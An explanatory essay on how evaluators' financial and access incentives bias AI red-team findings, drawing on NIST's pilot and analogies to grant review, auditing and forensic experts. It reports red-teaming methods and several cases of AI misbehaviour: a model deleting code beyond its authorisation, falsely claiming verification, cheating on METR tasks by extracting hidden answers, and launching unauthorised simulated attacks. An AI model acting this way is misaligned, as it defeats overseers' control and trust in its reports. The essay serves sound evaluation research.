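# How an Evaluator's Incentives Toward an AI Developer Bias Red-Team Findings

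## What a red-team finding is and how an evaluator's interests can change it

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and it was used in computer security before artificial intelligence. An AI red-teamer, who may be a person or another AI model, sends a chatbot or software agent inputs meant to produce outputs its makers wanted to prevent, such as instructions for a poison or a stranger's home address. The developer, the company that built the model, uses the results to fix the model and decide on its release. It usually publishes a summary in the system card, a document released with the model describing its capabilities and safety tests. Regulators, customers and journalists who read that summary can seldom repeat the tests, so they rely on the evaluator, the person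 or organisation that did the testing.

Evaluators have interests in the companies they test. A contractor hopes for another contract, and a rival laboratory may want the model to look bad. Incentive bias is a systematic change in what an evaluator finds or reports, caused by what it stands to gain or lose. A tester has this bias if it overlooks more flaws in a client's models than in a stranger's because one of them is a client, but not if it simply misses a flaw out of tiredness.

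### One test, from instructions to score

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement standards. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications. In one task, chatbots had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.

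NIST (2025) told its testers to make the application reveal plot twists and endings. Testers could also succeed by getting it to withhold something harmless, such as which other shows the main actors had appeared in. NIST's briefing slides, *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, suggest fill-in-the-blank prompts and chains of questions that gradually lead the chatbot towards the forbidden answer. For example, a tester might type most of a sentence about the final episode and ask the chatbot to complete it.

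After each session, the tester recorded how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it had taken. Separate assessors then read the dialogues and judged whether the chatbot had broken its guardrail, the rule on what it may and may not share. They gave 741 answers across all the pilot's tasks and types of testing: 185 yes, 445 no and 111 "unable to determine". The assessors were therefore unable to decide 15% of the time, even though the subjects were only television, recipes and travel.

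The public saw the red-team finding as a row in a table. On the spoiler task, a product labeled "Application B" has a red-team score of 3.55 out of 10, where higher means riskier. This score averages 3.75 from the assessors and 3.34 from the testers' own answers. The product's overall score of 4.29 comes from sessions with ordinary users. In each of the table's three examples, the overall score equals the worst score from three types of testing, so someone who read only the top line for Application B would not see the red team's result.

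*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw exists whether or not anybody has noticed it. A finding is a failure that the evaluator has observed, even if nobody else learns of it. A report is what the evaluator tells the developer or the public. For example, the tester who coaxed out an ending had a finding at that moment, while 3.55 is part of a report.

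### Who does the testing

In a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre sorts evaluators by their distance from the developer. In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model and has the deepest access. Access here means what an evaluator may see and use, such as the public product, a version without safeguards, or internal documents. Second-party evaluators work by contract or invitation. Longpre's examples are the UK government's AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. Third-party evaluators, who may be academics, journalists or users, have no such arrangement, and Longpre considers them the most independent.

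Usage of "third-party" varies. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses it for outside assessors whom a developer engages. The narrower sense makes clear who arranged the assessment.

| Evaluator | Party | What may hang on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | First | Salary, shares, a launch date |
| Paid contractor | Second | The fee and the next contract |
| Unpaid non-profit | Second if invited, otherwise third | Future access, donors, reputation |
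| Rival developer | Third, or second by agreement | Customers; the rival's treatment in return |
| Academic | Usually third | Publications and attention |
| Bounty hunter | In between: the developer invites everyone | A reward for each flaw the developer accepts |
| Government institute | Usually second | Future access, the government's policy aims |

One company may deal with several kinds of evaluator at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced this, Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic has also begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Both are embedded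 evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore has little need for developers' fees, but it cannot do embedded work unless a developer lets it in.

### Where interests enter

In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers choose the evaluators, bringing them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and decide what is meaningful. This choice can bias the published record even if every evaluator is honest, because a developer can hire the milder ones. Some models may also go untested. In the pilot, organisations put their own applications forward, since NIST opens its evaluations to anyone willing to submit technology and follow the rules. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) left out several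 companies' closed models because the companies did not answer requests for permission to attack them.

That work also gives the best measurement of how scope can affect findings. Scope is the set of behaviours and system parts that the evaluator is asked or allowed to test. The researchers took five real sets of red-teaming instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Naming a different kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. Around 17% of attacks succeeded overall, and a factor of 1.24 would raise that to about 20%.

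Attacks on one well-guarded model succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they also singled out a recipe for the poison ricin. A developer that wanted a favorable result could therefore ask a narrow question about its best-defended topic, and the evaluator could answer it honestly. Feffer and colleagues call coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". Nobody in their experiment had a stake in the outcome, so it measures how much the choice of instructions can change a finding, not how often anyone takes advantage of this.

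An evaluator's effort is harder to trace than the scope of its tests. In a review of 228 earlier exercises and methods, time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the tester's skill and creativity. An evaluator that stops after one uneventful afternoon can truthfully write that it found nothing, and no document will show what a second week would have turned up. A fixed fee pays the same whether the evaluator stops or continues, while a bounty gives it a reason to continue because it pays only for a flaw.

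Then the tester has to decide whether an answer counts as a failure, and how serious a one. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight common judging methods to 1,040 answers that two language models had given under one type of automated attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method and the model. All eight methods counted 10 answers as successful attacks and 918 as unsuccessful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had marked as real successes. For example, one model responded to a request for fake news with a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two methods flagged the story for violence, and two others classed it as parody.

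The pass mark also changed the result. On one five-point scale, counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%. An evaluator could therefore cut the reported rate by more than two-thirds without hiding or altering any answers. Readers would often be unable to tell, since 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed do not define harm.

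Evaluators have a similar choice in how they word a finding. Suppose a chatbot revealed the ending in 4 of 40 attempts. An evaluator could accurately write either "testers extracted protected information" or "the safeguards held in 90% of attempts".

The last stage is publication, where the developer's interests may matter more than the evaluator's. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 may publish once the company has redacted confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Third parties face no such veto, but they have their own reasons to keep quiet or to publish quickly. According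 to Longpre, people who find a flaw tend to tell nobody because they are unsure where to report it, email one company, or post it on social media before somebody else does. Of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allow public disclosure and only three allow the reporter to stay anonymous.

### Suppression, leniency and exaggeration

Two evaluators can submit the same mild report for different reasons. One knows of a serious flaw and leaves it out to please the client, which is suppression. The other is unconsciously lenient. It stops testing a little early, reads a pirate story as parody and rates a borderline answer "minor", and it would sincerely deny that the client's money influenced it. This leniency is harder to deal with, because a rule against concealment doesn't apply when the evaluator has hidden nothing. Not every omission is bias, however. An evaluator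 may leave a working ricin recipe out of its report to protect the public.

An evaluator's interests can also encourage exaggeration. A rival, a bounty hunter or an academic in need of a striking result may gain by presenting a curiosity as a danger. Respectable methods can produce exaggerated findings, just as they can produce lenient ones. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier marked 45 answers as successful attacks when the human annotator had not. At least 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. An evaluator who wanted a high number could report the classifier's count and cite a well-known tool as its source.

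### How many flaws become public

A short formula shows how losses at the different steps combine:

Share of flaws made public = P(tested) × P(found if tested) × P(reported if found) × P(published if reported)

P stands for probability, and each factor after the first applies only to the flaws that passed the previous stage. The choice of evaluator affects all four factors. Scope and access mostly determine the first, while effort and skill mostly determine the second. Judgements of severity and wording affect the third, since an evaluator may leave out a flaw it considers trivial or describe it so vaguely that nobody would recognise it. The fourth depends on who controls publication.

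In this example, which uses invented numbers, two evaluators test a model with 100 flaws. A contractor with wide access has factors of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. An outsider who can use only the public product has factors of 0.4, 0.3, 1 and 1.

| Flaws remaining after each step | Contractor | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | 100 | 100 |
| Within what the evaluator tests | 80 | 40 |
| Found | 40 | 12 |
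| Reported to the developer | 24 | 12 |
| Published | 12 | 12 |

The contractor found 40 flaws and the outsider found 12, but each published 12, so a reader who compared the two reports by length would call the evaluators equally good. The contractor left 16 flaws in its notes and reported the other 24 to the developer, 12 of which were never published. The developer can repair all 24, twice as many as it learns of from the outsider. The contractor could double its public total to 24 by publishing everything it reports to the developer. The outsider already publishes everything it finds, so it would need to test more, or test better, to raise its total.

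The two sets of 12 probably don't contain the same flaws. If each were a random draw from the 100, they would have only one or two in common. The real overlap is likely larger, since a flaw that is easy for one tester to find is often easy for another. But the contractor can reach flaws that the public product hides, and the flaws missing from the contractor's published list may be the ones that embarrass the client most. The formula doesn't capture this because it counts every flaw equally. It also leaves out false alarms, so it can measure leniency but not exaggeration.

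A low factor does not prove bias either. The contractor's 0.5 for finding flaws might reflect a wish to please the developer or a lack of time, and the outsider's 0.3 might come from poor access alone. It is hard to tell which from the published reports. The factors can also influence one another. An evaluator that expects the developer to remove a certain kind of finding has less reason to look for it, so a restriction on publishing would look like a failure to find flaws.

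## How to tell bias from differences in access, skill and scope

Suppose a contractor reports three failures in a model and a university team reports fifteen. The contractor may have been lenient because the developer was its client. It may also have had two days when the university had two months, or tested an older version, or looked for help with biological weapons while the academics looked for racial stereotypes. Any of these could explain the contractor's shorter list, so we can't tell from the lists alone whether the contractor was biased.

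*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on an existing standard to say that a credible outside evaluator needs adequate technical access, computing power and time, as well as freedom to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results. Computing power alone can differ greatly between evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat a model's safeguards on many different requests. That would take about 80 years on a single chip of the kind OpenAI used as its unit. If a university team searched the same model and found no universal jailbreak, that would not show that the team had been lenient.

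Findings can also differ because evaluators tested different versions of a model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version, settings and uses the evaluator examined, and that an update calls for a new review. If the developer changed the model in June, a tester who finds nothing in July does not contradict one who found something in May.

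Evaluators with identical evidence can also disagree because they treat missing evidence differently. Buck, of the research organisation Redwood, gives an example in a post on the forum LessWrong. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. An evaluator that used its best guess would have given a different mark. Guessing lets a developer with poor security benefit from keeping quiet, while assuming the worst sometimes produces wrong ratings. A reader who saw only the two marks might suspect that one of the evaluators was biased for or against Google.

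The word "evaluator" covers different jobs. Buck separates generating facts, such as by running attacks on a model, from analysing evidence gathered by others. METR does both. It has tested models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote. Several institutions may also share one test. In a joint exercise of government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. The three countries did not have equal power over the exercise's findings.

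### What a clean comparison needs

A clean comparison would give every evaluator the same model version, access, instructions and number of hours, and randomly assign which evaluators had something to gain from the developer. Random assignment matters because people who seek out contracts may differ from people who avoid them in skill, caution or opinion of the company. With enough evaluators, those differences are spread evenly between the groups, and any remaining gap comes from the incentive. Whoever scores the findings should not know which group produced them.

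An experiment on peer review could be adapted to red-teaming. In *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations*, Uchida (2025) randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not. Each of 657 submitted papers went at random to two reviewers who saw the names and two who did not, so Uchida could compare judgements of the same paper. Hiding the names helped early-career applicants and those from lower-ranked institutions. A red-teaming version would send each model to two testers who expected more work from its developer and two who did not. Researchers have run similar experiments on payment in other professions.

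AI developers don't choose their evaluators at random, and they give the ones they choose more access, so evaluators with a stake in the developer usually have more access too. The effects of the stake and the access may cancel out, as in the invented case of the contractor and the outsider who each published 12 flaws.

Crossed testing could separate some of these effects without a lottery. Suppose evaluator A works for developer X, evaluator B works for developer Y, and both test both models with equal access. A reports 10 flaws in X's model and 20 in Y's. B reports 15 in each. If A were simply less skilled, both of its counts would fall. If X's model were simply safer, both evaluators would find fewer flaws in it. Subtracting one evaluator's gap from the other's removes both effects:

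(10 − 20) − (15 − 15) = −10

The remaining 10 flaws measure how far the two evaluators together favour their own clients. The subtraction fails if A specialises in the kind of flaw that Y's model has, and two evaluators are too few to rule that out. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this arrangement when they tested each other's models in 2025.

### Developers and outsiders cover different topics

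*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of developers with outsiders. It examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them purely third-party. It looked for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

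A report scored 0 on a topic it did not mention, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. In a statistical model that adjusted for the developer, its region and the year, the odds of a higher score were 9 to 106 times lower for developers' reports, depending on the topic.

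Much of this gap may come from how the two samples were collected. Reuel and colleagues gathered whatever developers had published about their models, including documents with nothing on social impacts. They found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so an academic who never studied bias could not lower the third-party average. Third-party papers also do not seem to have lost points for topics they left out, since a paper that covered only bias could average at most 0.43 across all seven topics. A developer's report that covered bias just as well and left out the other topics would get that 0.43.

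The score also measures how detailed the reporting is, not whether the tests were sound or how many failures they exposed. The comparison leaves out the middle of the range, which is evaluations that developers had arranged with METR, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, because these mostly concerned topics such as biosecurity. The researchers have their own interests, and disclose that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

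Access explains part of the pattern. Outsiders gave the most thorough accounts of bias, unequal performance and sensitive content, which they can study by prompting a public model. They published almost nothing on the working conditions of data labellers, which only the developer can document. Even so, only about 8% of first-party reports mentioned those conditions.

Access can't explain why developers stopped reporting things they know. First-party reports averaged 2.25 on environmental costs for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The earlier group had only four models, and the mix of companies changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. A developer that once published its energy use has the skill to do so again. In ten interviews with people from model developers, one person said of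 bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. These remarks are direct evidence of motive, but they come from a handful of people and concern omissions by developers. They don't show that outside evaluators become lenient when a developer pays them.

### Four evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol

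When evaluators test the same model, differences between models can't explain why their findings differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in summer 2026, is a good case because four kinds of evaluator have published results on it.

OpenAI used material that nobody else could use, its own employees' sessions with coding agents. It cut the sessions off partway and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. An automated monitor then graded the continuations for misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions of the second-highest severity, which OpenAI defines as things a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real session, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it killed processes and removed working copies of code on three other machines. In another, it wrote in a research draft that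 it had verified an equation when it had not.

METR (2026) tested the final version of the model and a "railfree" one, and could read the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and does not state how many days it had. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The attempt failed because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

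| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR published all three time-horizon figures and called none of them robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same evaluator, data and level of access. It isn't obvious which figure a lenient evaluator would prefer, since a long time horizon looks dangerous to a regulator and impressive to a customer.

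AISI, a government institute, and FAR.AI, an outside non-profit, asked different questions about GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. AISI told Astra to complete a cybersecurity test and counted how often it attacked targets that nobody had authorised. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was harmed. Sol, included for comparison, made such attacks at a lower rate than Astra. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

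| Evaluator | What it reported about GPT-5.6 Sol | Access and timing | Could access alone explain why the others did not report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer | More severe unwanted actions than GPT-5.5 in coding work | Employees' sessions and the model's reasoning, before and during internal use | Yes, since outsiders cannot search those sessions |
| METR, invited non-profit | Record cheating rate in its setup; no reliable time horizon | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning; number of days not given | Partly, since its choice of tasks mattered too |
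| AISI, government institute | Fewer unauthorised attacks than GPT-6 Astra | Simulated systems; Astra tested before release with its cyber filters off | No, it tested for a different danger |
| FAR.AI, outside non-profit | Safeguards held against misuse | Same conditions for all four models; results in July 2026 | No, it tested the safeguards against a human attacker |

Most of the differences in this table can be explained without appealing to the evaluators' motives. METR's post might sound harsher than OpenAI's card, because METR describes a record rate of cheating while OpenAI stresses that the absolute rate of misbehaviour "remains low". Both descriptions can be accurate, since METR set long, difficult tasks that reward cheating, while OpenAI measured misbehaviour across employees' everyday work.

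Evaluations that name the same model may have tested different versions of it. In August 2026, OpenAI issued a separate card for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller model Luna. A result published under the same name in September may therefore be about a different version from the one METR tested in June.

METR's view that the model's open misbehaviour was a reassuring sign is harder to assess. METR reasoned that a company that catches cheating would probably also catch something worse, and that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model could have learned to hide them. The argument is reasonable and METR gives its grounds for it, but an evaluator that hoped to be invited back might also find it attractive. To tell whether METR's relationship with OpenAI influenced the judgement, someone without such a relationship would have to study the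 same incidents, some of which METR knew about only because OpenAI had shared them.

Agreement between evaluators with different interests is more informative here. OpenAI and METR both reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. A developer, a non-profit and a government institute therefore all disclosed the same kind of failure, although each had some reason to stay on good terms with developers or customers. Their incentives may still have affected other findings.

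A lack of findings from an evaluator needs the same care. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. AISI had also stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident, disclosed in August, in which AI agents under test acted against real people. It had resumed most of its testing by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Either the lack of access or the pause in testing could explain a lack of AISI cyber findings from those weeks, so both would need to be considered before leniency.

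### Connected reviewers can be biased and still more accurate

Grant review has given researchers a better chance to measure bias and knowledge separately. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of working scientists score grant applications. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area knows more about it but may also want that area to be funded. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them and estimated both effects.

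Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules already barred co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part. Li also needed to measure the quality of applications, including rejected ones. Applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research they proposed, and published it with or without the money, so Li matched the titles of applications to later papers and counted those papers' citations.

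The hardest problem was that good scientists get more citations from everybody, including reviewers, so their success might reflect merit. Li's solution was to use the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. The two groups have similar publication records, but permanent members do more of the initial scoring and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equally many reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent ones. In simplified form, the equation is:

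Chance of funding = a₁ × (number of close permanent reviewers) + a₂ × (quality, if at least one permanent reviewer is close) + a₃ × (quality) + controls

The term a₁ measures bias, which is the boost an applicant gets from a close permanent reviewer regardless of quality. The term a₂ measures expertise, which is how much more strongly the committee responds to quality when such a reviewer is present.

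The estimates of bias and expertise were both positive. Bias raised an application's chance of funding by about half a percentage point for each close permanent reviewer, when the average chance was 21.4%. An application would need roughly 75 more future citations to get the same boost on merit. Because of expertise, 100 extra future citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points with a close permanent reviewer, compared with 0.67 points without one. A weak applicant could therefore be hurt by a close reviewer, who was better placed to see the weakness.

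Li then recalculated each committee's choices as if no applicant had a close permanent reviewer. This changed the funding outcome for about 2,500 of 93,558 applications. Applicants with close reviewers won 4.5% fewer grants, but the chosen projects earned 2 to 3% fewer citations. American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published version, puts the loss at around 3%. The margin is narrow, and Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

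So a rule that excluded every evaluator with a connection could make judgements less accurate. Li's theoretical model also shows when excluding them would make judgements more accurate. Suppose a committee should fund only projects worth more than 10, because its next best option is worth 10. A reviewer who gains a private benefit of 2 from a project will recommend anything that seems worth more than 8. The committee can still follow this advice as long as the recommended projects are worth more than 10 on average. If the private benefit were 9, the reviewer would recommend almost everything, the average would probably fall below 10, and the committee would do better to ignore the advice. By the same logic, a red-team report from a connected evaluator is useful only if the information gained through the connection outweighs the bias it introduces.

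The size of Li's estimate does not carry over to AI testing, because NIH reviewers favoured research that interested them and the study did not involve a fee or the threat of losing access. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Li warned that a clubby field may put off newcomers, and nobody can count the work they would have done. Closeness does not always produce favour. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) points to an experiment in which reviewers closer to an applicant's field gave harsher evaluations.

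A biologist can't know a field deeply without having worked in it, so expertise comes with sympathy for the field. An AI evaluator's ties to a developer are easier to reform, because much of what the evaluator gains from them is access, and a developer or a law could grant the same access to an evaluator that takes no money from the company.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

When two teams test the same model, the overlap between their lists of flaws gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

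Suppose team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team A found 12 of B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, then A found 40% of the total, and 40 is 40% of 100. As a formula:

Estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ flaws in common = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total. The teams must also agree on what counts as the same flaw. If they described four of the shared flaws so differently that nobody matched them, the overlap would fall to 8 and the estimated total would rise to 150.

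The method assumes that if one team finds a flaw, the other team is no more or less likely to find it than it would otherwise be. These invented cases show several ways evaluators' interests can break this assumption.

| Case | A reports | B reports | In common | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| A leaves out a random half of its findings | 20 | 30 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
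| A leaves out 10 flaws that B did not find | 30 | 30 | 12 | 75 | 100 |
| Both mostly find the easy flaws | 40 | 30 | 18 | 67 | 150 |
| Neither tests an area with 60 more flaws | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 160 |

Random omissions by A don't bias the estimate, because they shrink A's list and the overlap in proportion. But selective omissions distort it. If A is a contractor that hides only what an outsider could not have discovered, the estimate falls to 75 and the model looks safer. Shared skill also lowers the estimate, since the findings of two teams that use the same well-known attacks will overlap heavily, and the teams will seem to have found nearly everything.

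In the last case, the developer has steered both teams away from the same area. Their contracts may exclude the model's behaviour on the company's internal systems, or both teams may want another invitation and avoid a topic that would embarrass the developer. Neither team finds the 60 flaws in that area, so the calculation gives the same 100 as in the first case. Adding a third or fourth team under the same restriction would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be wrong. Only a team free to test the excluded area, or known flaws planted there in advance, could show that the teams are missing flaws.

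## Payment, shared funders and job prospects

An evaluator has a financial conflict of interest when it, its staff or its funders stand to gain or lose money depending on what it finds. The conflict comes from the evaluator's situation, so an evaluator can have one and still report every flaw. Financial auditors, who check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, have faced this problem since at least the 1920s. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) quotes a US rule from 2000 under which an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

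Money can influence an AI evaluator in several ways, and some reward leniency more directly than others.

| Interest | Example | What a mild report could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | The developer pays the same for a month of testing whatever the result | Nothing extra, though stopping early saves work |
| Fee that depends on the result | The developer adds a bonus if the model passes | The bonus |
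| Repeat business | The evaluator hopes to test the next model too | A better chance of another contract |
| Shared donor or investor | A donor funds the evaluator and owns shares in the developer | More valuable shares for the donor, and perhaps a larger grant |
| Future job | A tester would like to work for the developer | A better chance of an offer |

For a paid evaluator that deliberately weighs its options, a short sum describes the temptation:

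Gain from a mild report = extra fee + (rise in the chance of another contract × profit from that contract) − (chance of discovery × penalty)

A flat fee stops the current payment from depending on the findings, but the evaluator can still gain from a mild report through repeat business. As an invented example, suppose a mild report raises the chance of another contract from 50% to 80%, and that contract would bring a profit of $1 million. The mild report is then worth an expected $300,000 to the evaluator. If there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers the omission, and discovery would cost the evaluator $1 million, the expected gain falls to $200,000.

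### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment on factories in western India changed all three terms. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and files a report that goes to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably skipped many of the measurements they reported.

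The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so that it could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

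Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' numbers with the independent readings in both groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
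| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' and colleges' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually spread around their average. The minus signs mean that auditors reported less pollution than the colleges found. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% did.

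Auditors under the old rules also reported fewer very clean plants than there were. A lenient auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to take a sample. Some of the false readings therefore probably saved the auditor work, whether or not they helped the client.

The result does not seem to be due to the new rules attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The evidence is weaker in the strictest within-firm comparison, which also subtracts the colleges' reading at each plant. That estimate was smaller, and chance could have produced one that large about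 12% of the time.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had consequences.

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They doubt that some parts would work alone. Auditors could keep a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and checks would do less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

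Two findings provide some evidence about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although the researchers did not randomise the bonus. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently checked their work at one of those plants, which suggests that checking improves accuracy by itself. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors.

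### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

Red-teamers often have to judge how dangerous an answer is. That is closer to estimating whether a sex offender will offend again, as forensic psychologists do, than to measuring pollution, which has a true level that a second team can measure. In American courts, both the prosecution and the defence call such psychologists as experts.

Experts on opposite sides often disagree, but court records can't show whether lawyers chose experts who already favored their side or the experts began to favor it after being hired. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that, for this reason, most field studies can show partiality in real cases but can't explain it.

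*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The researchers offered 118 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on risk assessment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. They came back weeks later, met a real lawyer and scored offenders on two widely used risk instruments. The researchers had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but everyone received the same four files.

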